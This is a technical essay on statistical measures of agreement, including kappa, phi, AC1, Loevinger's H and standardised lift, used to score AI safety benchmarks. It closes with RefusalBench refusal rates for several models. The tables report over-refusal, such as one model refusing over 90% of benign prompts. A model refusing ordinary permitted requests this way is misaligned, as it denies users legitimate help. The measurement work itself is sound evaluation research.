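Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa*, explain why AC1 behaves this way. Its term for chance agreement, 2m(1 − m), is the probability that two raters disagree if they flag independently at the same rate m. AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected disagreement. For a given level of agreement, it rises as the classes become more skewed, while kappa falls. In their example, two raters each say "yes" to 90% of cases and disagree as often as those totals permit. They agree on 80% of cases, and AC1 is 0.76 while kappa is −0.11. Similarly, if two judges each mark a random 1% of responses as violations, they agree on 98% of responses and their AC1 is 0.98.

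Wongpakaran and colleagues (2013), including Gwet, object in *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* that kappa's expected agreement can be anywhere from 0 to 1, when it should never exceed 0.5. The 0.5 limit follows if guessing means flipping a coin. If two careful people read 100 prompts and 95 are obviously harmless, hardly any of their agreement is due to luck, and Cohen's e overstates how much is.

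A two-by-two table can't distinguish careful raters from lazy ones who nearly always answer "harmless". Using AC1 in effect means assuming that the lopsided totals reflect certainty. A safety tester usually wants to rule out the possibility that the raters were lazy, so kappa is the safer default. A second look at the rare cases can settle whether the raters were careful.

### Feinstein and Cicchetti's two paradoxes

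The best-known criticisms of kappa come from two 1990 articles by Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014) illustrate them in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* with tables of 100 cases each. Five of those tables appear here.

| Table | Both yes | Only A yes | Only B yes | Both no | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 9 | 6 | 45 | 85% | 0.70 |
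| 2 | 80 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 85% | 0.32 |
| 3 | 90 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 90% | −0.05 |
| 4 | 45 | 15 | 25 | 15 | 60% | 0.13 |
| 5 | 25 | 35 | 5 | 35 | 60% | 0.26 |

The first paradox is that high agreement can come with a low kappa. Tables 1 and 2 both have 85% agreement, but kappa drops from 0.70 to 0.32 when most cases are "yes". In Table 3, agreement is 90% and kappa is slightly negative.

The low values look less strange given how rarely the raters agreed on the less common answer, "no". In table 2, at least one rater said "no" in 20 cases, but both did in only 5. In table 3, they never said it about the same case. If "no" means "this response is dangerous", a tester would want to know about this disagreement. The skew alone also doesn't explain the drop between tables 1 and 2. If we treat rater A's answers as the truth, rater B's J is 0.70 in table 1 and 0.39 in table 2, so B is much worse in table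 2 at telling A's "yes" cases from A's "no" cases.

The second paradox is that kappa can be higher when the raters' totals differ more. In both tables 4 and 5, the raters agree 60% of the time and rater A says "yes" 60 times. Rater B says "yes" 70 times in table 4 and only 30 times in table 5, yet kappa is twice as high in table 5. This is because the agreement expected by chance is lower in table 5 (46%, against 54% in table 4), so the same observed agreement is further above it.

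This is a weakness when two people are supposed to apply the same standard, and Shankar and Bangdiwala call it the opposite of what one would want. Scott's pi avoids much of the problem by using one rate pooled across both raters. Unequal totals do keep kappa below 1, which Warrens notes is appropriate for a measure of agreement. Some researchers nevertheless divide kappa by the largest value it can reach with those totals.

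The second paradox can be an advantage when one of the two sets of labels is the ground truth. Suppose two models each make 10 errors on a test with 10 harmful and 90 harmless prompts. The first refuses 5 harmful and 5 harmless prompts, and its kappa is 0.44. The second refuses all 10 harmful prompts and 10 harmless ones, and its kappa is 0.62. Their accuracy is the same, but kappa is higher for the model that misses no harmful prompts. If 90 of the prompts were harmful and 10 harmless, kappa would be higher for a model that refused too little than for one that made as many errors by refusing too much, and a safety tester might well object to that.

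Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend replacing kappa with Bangdiwala's B, which is (a² + d²)/[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)]. B stays close to the raw agreement on skewed tables, which they consider an advantage. This resolves the first paradox but loses the information that made kappa useful. On the 100-prompt test, B is 0.87 for the model and 0.90 for the program that refuses nothing. In table 3 it is 0.895, even though the raters never agreed on a "no".

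### Is dependence on the base rate a defect?

Werner Vach argued in 2005 that kappa's dependence on prevalence, the medical term for the base rate, doesn't matter. Vach and Gerke restate this defence, arguing that any reasonable measure has to take into account both the agreement and how common each answer is. If two raters each say "yes" half the time, 80% agreement is well above the 50% that independent raters would reach. If they each say it 90% of the time, 80% is the lowest agreement possible, so a measure should not score the two cases equally.

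People who need to interpret a single kappa object that it changes with prevalence even when raters agree equally often. In *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ*, de Vet, Mokkink and colleagues (2013) compare two tables, and in both, rheumatologists agree on 38 of 46 radiographs. Kappa is 0.63 when the doctors see the disease progressing in 37% of the images, and about 0.45 when they see it in 80%. A doctor can't tell from either kappa how often a colleague would give the same diagnosis. The usual remedy, which Cicchetti and Feinstein also suggested, is to report agreement separately for positive and negative cases.

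Both sides are right about different uses. Kappa's dependence on the base rate is informative when the test set resembles the setting where people will use the system. At a base rate of 1%, a system with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1 raises 11 false alarms for every correct one, and a kappa of 0.14 reflects this problem better than a J of 0.80. Thompson and Walter (1988), in *A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient*, give another reason to value the dependence. Labelling errors make the relationship between two variables look weaker than it is, and under certain conditions kappa indicates by how much.

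But Vach's defence relies on the base rate being a fact about the world, whereas in most safety benchmarks it depends on how many prompts of each kind the designers wrote or collected. A detector with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1 on both sets would have a kappa of 0.80 on BeaverTails, where 57% of the items are harmful, and 0.69 on the detector set with 282 harmful items out of 1,688, only because the base rates differ.

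The mix of harmful and harmless prompts can even determine which system scores higher. The narrow detector from the earlier example has a higher kappa than the broad one if fewer than one prompt in twelve is harmful, and a lower kappa if the proportion is larger. The test set's designers could reverse the ranking by adding harmless prompts, without either detector changing its behaviour on either class. This dependence on the mix is a defect when comparing results between test sets, and TPR and FPR, or J, are better for that purpose. On a single test set, kappa's ranking is trustworthy only if the mix is realistic or the ranking would stay the same under a plausible change in the mix.

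The problem also grows with the skew, but slowly at first. For the system with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1, kappa falls from 0.80 on a balanced test to 0.79 at a base rate of 60% and 0.72 at 80%. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec et al., 2017) suggests switching to a measure such as AC1 when one outcome makes up more than 60% of cases, which seems far too early.

### The case against kappa as a classifier score

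David Powers, a computer scientist, objected in 2012 that kappa depends on the skew of the data and on how often the classifier gives each answer, so the same system can get a very different kappa on data with the opposite skew. For example, the broad detector's kappa falls from 0.44 to 0.26 if 95% of the prompts are harmful instead of 5%, although its TPR and FPR stay the same. For most evaluations Powers preferred informedness, which equals J when there are two classes. J is a good measure of how well a system separates harmful from harmless prompts, but it can't show whether alarms will usually be right, so a tester who drops kappa also needs to report precision at a realistic base rate.

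Delgado and Tibau (2019), in *Why Cohen’s Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification*, make the stronger criticism that a worse classifier can have a higher kappa. In one of their examples, put in terms of refusals, a model refuses one of two harmless prompts and one of five harmful ones, and its kappa is −0.21. If it instead refuses only one of 100 harmful prompts, it is clearly worse, but its kappa rises to −0.02. Phi correctly falls from −0.30 to −0.49.

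All their examples of this reversal have negative kappas, and with two classes it can't happen when kappa is positive. Adding missed harmful prompts makes ad − bc smaller and the denominator larger, so a positive kappa always falls. Their two-class examples also change the number of harmful prompts, so the two models don't take the same test. The finding is still a useful warning about systems that do worse than chance, such as a judge with its labels reversed. A kappa of −0.02 could come from such a judge or from one that guesses, and readers need the table to tell which.

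Chicco, Warrens and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more informative than Cohen's kappa*, also recommend phi, which they call the MCC. Kappa is the harmonic mean of (ad − bc)/[p(1 − q)] and (ad − bc)/[q(1 − p)], and phi is their geometric mean. In the 100-prompt example, the two quantities being averaged are 0.76 and 0.41, so kappa is 0.53 and phi is 0.56. Phi is always at least as far from 0 as kappa, and the two are equal when the system makes as many false alarms as misses.

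Chicco and colleagues concede that the difference is negligible for classifiers that do better than chance. The largest gap they found between positive scores was 0.11, and Delgado and Tibau's formula allows about 0.13. Chicco and colleagues' strongest cases against kappa again involve classifiers that get everything wrong. In one, every item is positive and the classifier labels them all negative, so kappa is 0, while they count phi as −1. But when a test set has only one class, phi is strictly undefined (0/0) and kappa is 0 for almost any classifier.

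Switching to phi also does little to reduce the dependence on the base rate. For the system with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1, phi falls from 0.80 to 0.26 as the base rate drops from 50% to 1%. At a 5% base rate, phi is also higher for the narrow detector than for the broad one, though only by 0.51 to 0.49. A tester who rejects kappa because it depends on the base rate should therefore reject phi too.

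### Why "substantial" means different things on different tests

Many papers translate kappa into words with a scale that Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* lists the scale as poor for values of 0 or less, slight up to 0.20, fair from 0.21 to 0.40, moderate from 0.41 to 0.60, substantial from 0.61 to 0.80 and almost perfect above that. Landis and Koch acknowledged that the cut-offs were arbitrary, but recommended them as a guide.

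The scale does not adjust for the base rate. A system with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1 is rated "substantial" on a balanced test, "moderate" when 10% of items are harmful and "slight" when 1% are. The next table shows how low the FPR must be for a system with a TPR of 0.9 to reach a kappa of 0.61.

| Base rate | Highest FPR that still counts as "substantial" |
|---|---|
| 50% | 29% |
| 10% | 9% |
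| 1% | 1% |

A detector that flags more than a quarter of harmless prompts can thus reach "substantial" agreement on a balanced test, but only a very good detector can reach it when 1% of items are harmful. A system that is right about 99% of each class has a kappa of 0.66 when 1% of items are harmful, but only 0.16 when 0.1% are. A teaching text, *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, therefore slightly overstates the problem when it warns that kappa will almost always be small if one category is much rarer than the other, unless agreement is perfect. Even so, readers should check the base rate before taking the near-zero kappas in some recent safety papers as a sign of poor agreement.

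Landis and Koch's labels don't carry over to the other coefficients either. In Wongpakaran and colleagues' study, one pair of raters diagnosing schizoid personality disorder had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757, so their agreement was "moderate" by kappa and "substantial" by AC1. Vach and Gerke regard pressure on researchers to switch to AC1 and keep the old labels as "whitewashing the deficits of binary assessment rules".

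## Rescaling by the lowest and highest attainable values: Loevinger's H and standardised lift

A system can reach the maximum kappa or phi of 1 only if it flags exactly as many items as are harmful. The model in the 100-prompt example refuses 17 prompts when only 10 are harmful. With 17 refusals, at least 7 must be wrong, and kappa can be at most 0.70. Several statisticians have therefore proposed dividing a score by the highest value possible given the numbers of flagged and harmful items, or measuring where it lies between the lowest and highest possible values. Whether this improves the score depends on whether the flag rate is taken as given or is part of what the test should measure.

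### How unequal totals cap phi and kappa

The share of items that are both harmful and flagged, a, can't be larger than the share that are harmful, p, or the share that are flagged, q. Since ad − bc equals a − pq, the cap on a also caps ad − bc:

ad − bc ≤ min(p, q) − pq = min(p(1 − q), q(1 − p))

In the example, p(1 − q) is 0.10 × 0.83 = 0.083 and q(1 − p) is 0.17 × 0.90 = 0.153. The cap is the smaller number, 0.083, and the model's actual value is 0.063.

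Phi and kappa each divide ad − bc by a quantity that depends only on p and q, so each has its own cap:

highest phi = min(p(1 − q), q(1 − p)) / √[p(1 − p)q(1 − q)]

highest kappa = 2 × min(p(1 − q), q(1 − p)) / [p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)]

The next table gives both caps for a test on which 10% of the prompts are harmful.

| Flag rate | Highest phi | Highest kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| 5% | 0.69 | 0.64 |
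| 10% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.02 |

A model that refuses half the prompts on this test can't have a kappa above 0.20, even if it refuses every harmful one. Warrens (2013) writes in *On Association Coefficients, Correction for Chance, and Correction for Maximum Value* that phi can equal 1 only if both shares are one half. That condition is too strict, since a model that refuses exactly the 10 harmful prompts has a phi of 1. Phi can reach both −1 and 1 only if both shares are one half.

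The cap on phi is a problem when nobody expects the two totals to match. *Measuring Dependence between Events* (Pohle, Dimitriadis and Wermuth, 2024) uses records from a smallpox epidemic in Leicester in 1892–93. Of 199 vaccinated patients, 197 recovered, compared with 139 of 158 unvaccinated ones. If vaccination had made no difference, about 12 of the 21 deaths would have been among vaccinated patients, but only 2 were. Because 336 patients recovered and 199 were vaccinated, phi can't exceed 0.28, so its value of 0.23 makes the relationship look weaker than it is. Dividing phi by its cap gives 0.83, which is a fairer summary of how closely vaccination and survival went together.

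### Loevinger's H and Warrens's theorem

Loevinger's H divides ad − bc by its cap:

H = (ad − bc) / min(p(1 − q), q(1 − p))

For the model in the example, H is 0.063/0.083, or 0.76. Warrens proved in 2008 that correcting a score for both chance and the maximum turns it into H if the score can be written as k + va, where k and v may depend on p and q but on nothing else in the table. Accuracy has this form, because d = 1 − p − q + a and so a + d = 1 − p − q + 2a. TPR (a/p), precision (a/q), F1 (2a/(p + q)), J, kappa and phi also have it.

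The proof is short. Take any score S = k + va.

- A guesser with the same flag rate has an average overlap of pq, so its expected score is k + v × pq.
- The best system with that flag rate has an overlap of min(p, q), so its score is k + v × min(p, q).
- Subtracting the guesser's score from S leaves v(a − pq), and subtracting it from the best score leaves v(min(p, q) − pq).
- In the ratio of the two, k has already dropped out and v cancels, which leaves (a − pq)/(min(p, q) − pq), or H.

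The next table does the calculation for the 100-prompt model.

| Score | Model | Guesser | Best with 17 refusals | Position between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.890 | 0.764 | 0.930 | 0.76 |
| TPR | 0.800 | 0.170 | 1.000 | 0.76 |
| Precision | 0.471 | 0.100 | 0.588 | 0.76 |
| F1 | 0.593 | 0.126 | 0.741 | 0.76 |
| Youden's J | 0.700 | 0 | 0.922 | 0.76 |
| Kappa | 0.534 | 0 | 0.703 | 0.76 |
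| Phi | 0.559 | 0 | 0.737 | 0.76 |

Warrens makes the corrections one at a time and shows that their order doesn't matter. Correcting F1 for chance gives kappa, which is 0.534 here, and dividing that by kappa's cap gives 0.76. Dividing F1 by its cap first gives a measure that the palaeontologist G. G. Simpson proposed in 1943, which is 0.80 here. A guesser would average 0.17 on Simpson's measure, so correcting it for chance gives (0.80 − 0.17)/(1 − 0.17), again 0.76. Warrens's 2013 paper extends the result to tables with more than two categories.

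After both corrections, kappa, Scott's pi, PABAK and AC1 all give the same score, because each is a rescaled version of accuracy. That score is H if "chance" means a guesser whose flags are independent of the truth.

H also doesn't depend on how heavily each kind of error is weighted. Suppose a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm. The model's 2 misses and 9 false alarms then add up to 29 penalty points. The guesser averages 98.3 points, and the best possible set of 17 refusals gets 7. The model has therefore avoided (98.3 − 29)/(98.3 − 7) of the avoidable penalty, which is again 0.76. The weighting doesn't matter because H compares a system only with systems that flag equally often. When the number of refusals is fixed, removing a miss means moving a refusal from a harmless prompt to a harmful one, which also removes a false alarm.

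Scores that aren't linear in a, such as Gilbert's ratio of verification and Yule's Q, are outside the family. The statistician Udny Yule published Q = (ad − bc)/(ad + bc) in 1900. It is 0.95 for the 100-prompt model and, like H, it reaches 1 when either b or c is 0.

H can also fall far below −1, although Warrens gives its range as −1 to 1. A model that refuses all 90 harmless prompts and none of the 10 harmful ones has an H of −9, because ad − bc is −0.09 and the cap is 0.01. For negative values, the ecologist L. C. Cole used a different denominator, the largest negative association that the totals allow. His coefficient, C7, equals H when the association is positive but never goes below −1. Warrens shows that no single formula in the linear family is 0 at chance, 1 at the maximum and −1 at the minimum for all totals.

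### A coefficient with many inventors

Researchers in at least five fields have proposed this coefficient, often apparently without knowing of earlier versions. According to Warrens, who relies on a review by Klaus Krippendorff, the Italian statistician Rodolfo Benini discussed it in a 1901 textbook on demography. Johnson discussed it in 1945, and the psychologist Jane Loevinger used it in 1947 and 1948 to study how questions on a test go together. Cole published it as C7 in 1949 to measure how often two species live in the same places. Psychologists then derived it by dividing phi by its maximum ("phi/phi-max"), and Cohen discussed the corresponding version of kappa in his 1960 article.

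This coefficient is still little known under most of its names. Pohle and colleagues counted 131 Google Scholar results for Cole's coefficient in October 2024, compared with 34,400 for the Matthews correlation, which is phi. They also write that nobody had yet worked out confidence intervals for Cole's coefficient, but criminologists had published some for the same quantity in 1990.

The criminologists called it relative improvement over chance, or RIOC. Rolf Loeber and Thomas Dishion introduced it in 1983 in a review of studies that tried to predict which boys would become delinquent. The studies differed widely in their base rates and in the share of boys they labelled high-risk, which criminologists call the selection ratio. RIOC subtracts the expected accuracy from the observed accuracy and divides the result by the highest possible accuracy minus the expected accuracy, so by the theorem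 it equals H.

Barrett (2014), in *Help for Dichotomous Agreement Program v.3.2a*, quotes Loeber and Dishion's main evidence. Across the studies they reviewed, the plain improvement over chance correlated 0.54 with the base rate and 0.38 with the selection ratio, while RIOC correlated 0.13 and 0.22. They concluded that RIOC was the better overall measure because it depended less on the totals.

Loeber later argued for RIOC with the criminologist David Farrington and the statistician John Copas. *Pittsburgh Youth Study* (1990), by Copas and Loeber, derives RIOC's sampling distribution, confidence intervals, and tests for comparing RIOCs from different studies. It describes the correction for a mismatch between the base rate and the selection ratio as a unique advantage over other indices. RIOC's supporters also liked that it stays the same whatever costs and benefits a researcher attaches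 to the four outcomes.

These arguments are reasonable for a literature review. If one study labelled 10% of boys as high-risk and another labelled 40%, the difference may reflect the researchers' choice of cut-off and have little to do with how informative the predictor was. But the low correlations show only that RIOC varied less with the totals, not that it identified the more useful predictors. A court or school that acted on the predictions would also care a great deal about how many boys were wrongly labelled.

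In a manual, Barrett calls RIOC "extremely valuable" but advises against phi/phi-max because it can be more than twice as large as phi. RIOC and phi/phi-max are equal for positive associations, so the same objection applies to RIOC.

### What H measures in a detector or a refusing model

For a system scored against true labels, H has a simple form that depends on whether the system flags too much or too little:

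- If q is at least p, H = (TPR − q)/(1 − q).
- If q is at most p, H = (precision − p)/(1 − p).

Both follow from dividing the top and bottom of H by the smaller of p and q. They can also be written in terms of errors. If q is at least p, H is 1 minus the ratio of the system's misses to a guesser's expected misses. If q is at most p, the same holds with false alarms in place of misses. Kappa compares the system's total errors with the guesser's total, whereas H counts only the type of error the system makes less often. For example, a system that flags more items than are harmful must have more false alarms than misses, so H counts only its misses.

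A detector with no misses therefore has an H of 1, however many false alarms it raises. The exception is a detector that flags everything, for which H is undefined. A detector with no false alarms also has an H of 1, even if it catches only one harmful item. The next table compares two such detectors with a much better one, again on 10 harmful and 90 harmless prompts.

| Model refuses | Misses | False alarms | J | Kappa | Phi | H |
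|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful, 80 harmless | 0 | 80 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| 1 harmful, 0 harmless | 9 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| 9 harmful, 1 harmless | 1 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

H ranks the best model last. A single prompt can also change H a lot. If the first model had answered one of the 10 harmful prompts, its H would have been 0.09 instead of 1. A model that refused 89 of the 100 prompts at random would miss 1.1 harmful ones on average, so one miss is nearly as bad as guessing. Finley's tornado forecasts have an H of 0.53, but if he had forecast a single tornado all spring and been right, his H would have been 1.

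Roldán-Nofuentes and Sidaty-Regad (2024), in *Asymptotic confidence intervals for the difference and the ratio*, describe a weighted kappa used in medical statistics that generalises Cohen's kappa. The user picks a weight between 0 and 1 for misses, and false alarms get the rest. A weight of 0.5 gives Cohen's kappa, a weight of 1 gives (TPR − q)/(1 − q), and a weight of 0 gives (precision − p)/(1 − p). Phi and Cohen's kappa are both averages of these last two quantities. For a system that does better than chance, H is the larger of the two, so it is never lower than phi or Cohen's kappa.

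The choice of weights affects which test scores higher in one of their examples. The first test has a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.05, and the second has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.15, so both have a J of 0.75. When 5% of people have the disease, the tests also have the same weighted kappa if the weight on misses is 0.95, which makes a miss count 19 times as much as a false alarm. At that prevalence, Cohen's kappa is higher for the first test (0.55 against 0.33). H is higher for the second (0.88 against 0.78), because both tests flag more people than are ill and H then puts all the weight on misses.

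H is based on the same kind of error in those two tests, but often it isn't, because each system's own flag rate determines which error counts. In the test with 50 harmful prompts in 1,000, the broad detector flags 116 prompts, so its H of 0.77 is based on its misses. The narrow detector flags 44, so its H of 0.55 is based on its false alarms. Few testers would want to compare one detector's misses with another's false alarms. If the narrow detector raised 5 false alarms instead of 19, its H would rise to 0.82, above the broad detector's, although it would still miss 25 harmful prompts and the broad detector only 10.

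Pohle and colleagues give the general reason H doesn't suit this task. They distinguish between measuring dependence, which takes both totals as given, and measuring how close two events are to being the same. They consider Cole's C7 and Yule's Q good measures of dependence and phi a poor one. But a perfect classifier flags exactly the harmful items, so its flag rate has to match the base rate, and a classifier whose flag rate is wrong deserves a lower score. For evaluating classifiers, they recommend phi instead.

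H is more defensible when something other than the system fixes the flag rate. Suppose human reviewers can read 20 alerts a day, and each detector passes on the 20 items it rates as most suspicious. The reviewers' capacity then sets the flag rate, and H measures how well each detector chose its 20 items compared with random selection. But if all the detectors have the same flag rate on the same test, H ranks them the same way as accuracy, J, kappa and phi, because all five scores rise with a. On a single test, H can rank two better-than-chance systems differently from all four other scores only when the systems flag different numbers of items, and it does so because it doesn't penalise that difference. The new ranking is trustworthy only if the difference in flag rates is irrelevant.

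H is also hard to estimate precisely because it depends on whichever error is less common, which in the smallpox data is the 2 deaths among vaccinated patients. Pohle and colleagues' 90% confidence interval for H runs from 0.44 to 0.96, while the interval for phi runs from 0.16 to 0.30. Safety tests with a few dozen harmful prompts would often have the same problem.

### Why Warrens rejects H for agreement between raters

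Warrens recommends H for test items but not for measuring how much two raters agree. If one rater says "yes" more often than the other, they must disagree about some cases, and he argues that a measure of agreement shouldn't be 1 when this happens.

Suppose one judge marks 5 of 100 responses as violations and a second judge marks the same 5 and 25 others. H is 1, although the model's violation rate is 5% according to the first judge and 30% according to the second. Kappa is 0.22, the highest value possible with those totals.

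Not everyone accepts this argument. *Using relative improvement over chance (RIOC) to examine agreement between tests* recommends RIOC for comparing tests for developmental coordination disorder, which affects children's movement. It argues that kappa and phi tend to underestimate agreement when a disorder is very rare or very common, even if the tests are good. But kappa can still reach 1 for a rare disorder, for example when two tests each diagnose 2% of children. Its maximum falls below 1 only when the tests diagnose different numbers of children, which means they disagree about at least some of them.

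H can still help to explain a low kappa. In the two-judge example, an H of 1 means that the second judge marked every response the first judge marked. This suggests that the judges have different thresholds but otherwise assess the responses similarly, so clearer instructions might increase their agreement. If kappa and H are both low, different thresholds can't fully explain the disagreement.

### Lift and its bounds

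Standardised lift comes from data mining, where analysts search large collections of shopping baskets for rules such as "customers who buy A also buy B". *Lift* measures how much more often A and B occur together than they would if they were independent. *A Comparison of Commonly Used Interest Measures for Association Rules* traces it to a 1997 paper by Sergey Brin and colleagues, who called it "interest". In the notation of the two-by-two table,

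lift = a / (pq)

For the 100-prompt model, lift is 0.08/0.017, or 4.7, so harmful prompts are 4.7 times as common among the refused prompts as in the whole test (47% against 10%). A lift of 1 means the system does no better than chance.

Like phi, lift is limited by the totals. Since a is at most min(p, q), lift is at most 1/max(p, q), which is 5.9 for this model. If p and q add up to more than 1, some items must be both harmful and flagged, so a is at least p + q − 1 and lift is at least (p + q − 1)/(pq). Otherwise, lift can be as low as 0.

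McNicholas, Murphy and O'Regan (2008), in *Standardising the lift of an association rule*, proposed measuring where lift lies between these limits:

standardised lift = (lift − lowest lift) / (highest lift − lowest lift)

*Standardizing Interestingness Measures for Association Rules* (Shaikh, McNicholas and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the idea with two rules that both have a lift of 1.95. In the first, A appears in half of all transactions, so the lift can't exceed 2 and its standardised value is 1.95/2 = 0.975. In the second, C appears in a tenth of transactions, so the lift can reach 10 and its standardised value is 0.195.

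These figures assume that B is no more common than A, and that D is no more common than C. Each standardised value is then the percentage of transactions containing B that also contain A, or containing D that also contain C. A appears in 97.5% of transactions that contain B and 50% of all transactions, while C appears in 19.5% of those that contain D and 10% of all transactions. The standardised values distinguish two rules with the same lift, but they leave out the comparison with 50% and 10%, which was the reason for calculating lift.

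Shaikh and colleagues then tested standardisation on records of more than 340,000 traffic accidents in Belgium, which produced about 90,000 rules. They compared the rankings of the rules before and after standardising with Kendall's tau-b, which is 1 if two rankings are the same, −1 if they are reversed and about 0 if they are unrelated. For lift, tau-b was −0.033 on the accident data, so the two rankings were almost unrelated, and −0.264 on Reuters news stories. The ranking by Yule's Q changed less, with a tau-b of 0.657 on the accident data.

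These results show that standardisation can change the order of rules considerably, but not that the new order was better, because there was no independent record of which rules were interesting. Much of the reordering may also come from the thresholds that analysts use to discard rare or unreliable rules. A support threshold sets the minimum share of all transactions that contain both A and B, and a confidence threshold sets the minimum share of transactions containing A that also contain B. Rules that pass these thresholds can't have a very low lift, so Shaikh and colleagues raise the lower limit to match.

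Seven of the accident rules have almost identical lifts, from 1.951 to 1.952, but standardised values from 0.317 to 0.387. Without thresholds, the standardised values would be 0.96 or 0.97. The text gives the support threshold as 0.3, which can't be right because the seven rules have supports of about 0.203. The published values fit a threshold of 0.2. The rules' supports are only just above that, so tiny differences in support become much larger differences in the standardised score.

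*A Comparison of Commonly Used Interest Measures for Association Rules* points out that two rare items that happen to occur together once can have an enormous lift. Standardising also doesn't remove this weakness. If a test of 1,000 prompts has one harmful prompt and a system flags only that one, its lift is 1,000 and its standardised lift is 1, the highest possible, even though the evidence is a single prompt.

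### Standardised lift is always one of four familiar rates

A safety test normally has no support or confidence thresholds, because the tester wants to score every system. Multiplying each part of the formula by pq then gives

standardised lift = (a − L) / (U − L), where L = max(0, p + q − 1) and U = min(p, q)

L and U each have two possible values, so there are four cases. When p + q is at most 1, L is 0 and the score is the larger of a/p and a/q. When p + q is at least 1, L is p + q − 1, and a − L equals d, since d = 1 − p − q + a. The score is then d/(1 − q) if U is p, and d/(1 − p) if U is q.

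| Flag rate compared with base rate | p + q | Standardised lift equals | Value at chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| q ≥ p | at most 1 | TPR (recall), a/p | q |
| q ≤ p | at most 1 | Precision, a/q | p |
| q ≥ p | at least 1 | Negative predictive value, d/(1 − q) | 1 − p |
| q ≤ p | at least 1 | Specificity, d/(1 − p) | 1 − q |

Negative predictive value is the share of unflagged items that are harmless, and specificity is the share of harmless items that the system doesn't flag (1 − FPR). Standardised lift therefore always equals a rate that the tester could have reported under its usual name.

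Standardised lift can equal a different rate for different systems on the same test. On BioTIER, where a model should refuse 73% of the prompts, standardised lift equals precision for a model that refuses fewer than 27% of all the prompts, specificity for one that refuses between 27% and 73%, and negative predictive value for one that refuses more than 73%. Ranking three such models by standardised lift would compare three different quantities.

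Standardised lift is also not 0 for a system that guesses, as the last column of the table shows. If 10% of prompts are harmful and a program refuses 90% of all prompts at random, it refuses 90% of the harmful ones on average, and its standardised lift is 0.9. The 100-prompt model has a standardised lift of 0.8, so it scores lower than a program that ignores its input.

Shaikh and colleagues acknowledge that independent rules don't all get the same standardised lift. Their simulation with random shopping baskets may have made the problem look small because each item appeared in only 1% of baskets. Most standardised values were near 0. Without thresholds, two independent items with that frequency have a standardised lift of 0.01 on average, but the value would be 0.5 if each appeared in half the baskets.

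Correcting standardised lift for chance gives H, by Warrens's theorem, because standardised lift is linear in a and has a maximum of 1. For the 100-prompt model, the corrected score is (0.80 − 0.17)/(1 − 0.17), or 0.76. The correction doesn't remove the main weakness that standardised lift and H share. Both are 1 whenever a system makes no misses or no false alarms, unless it flags everything or nothing.

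Standardised lift penalises the remaining errors even less than H does. If the 100-prompt model refused 40 harmless prompts instead of 9, its standardised lift would still be 0.80, because it would still refuse 8 of the 10 harmful ones. H would fall from 0.76 to 0.62, because a guesser that refused 48 prompts instead of 17 would catch more of the harmful ones. Kappa would fall from 0.53 to 0.13.

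### One detector at three base rates

The last table adds H and standardised lift to the earlier scores for the system with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1.

| Base rate | J | Kappa | Phi | H | Standardised lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 1% | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

Standardised lift stays at 0.90 because it equals the TPR in all three rows. H rises slightly as harmful items become rarer because the system flags a smaller share of all items. A guesser with the same flag rate would miss more of the harmful ones, so the system's 10% miss rate looks better by comparison. A tester who saw only H or standardised lift could not tell that precision drops from 90% to 8%.

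## Scoring refusals on harmful and harmless prompts together

RefusalBench includes both harmful and harmless prompts, so its results can show how much the choice of score matters for real models. In May 2026, Weidener and colleagues ran its protein-design prompts five times each on 19 models with the same short system prompt. J and kappa rank some of these models differently, while H and standardised lift give more than half of them a perfect score of 1.

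### Two versions of J on RefusalBench

Weidener and colleagues calculate J with two different sets of harmful prompts, the 47 dual-use prompts from the matched triples and the 15 should-refuse prompts. The should-refuse prompts are blatant. Each asks for usable instructions for making something more harmful and mentions no defensive or medical purpose.

The paper's best-known result is a J of 0.787 for Grok 4.20, which refused 81.7% of the dual-use prompts and 3.0% of the benign ones. In the public table that Weidener and colleagues maintain, Grok's J is 0.97 because the table uses the should-refuse prompts instead, and Grok refused all of them. A note on the table calls this version "the paper's headline metric", but the paper's main analysis uses the dual-use version.

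| Model | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | Should-refuse refused | J, dual-use | J, should-refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.3% | 100% | 100% | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.3% | 42.1% | 10.7% | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% | 0.13 | 0.92 |
| GLM-5 | 0.4% | 8.9% | 73.3% | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 2.6% | 8.9% | 48.0% | 0.06 | 0.45 |
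| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% | 0.04 | 0.09 |

The dual-use version has the better design. It compares matched prompts scored by the same graders. It also has equal numbers of dual-use and benign prompts, so kappa equals J. Its weakness is the labels. The paper says the dual-use prompts keep a legitimate research context, so some of the refusals that raise this J may be mistakes.

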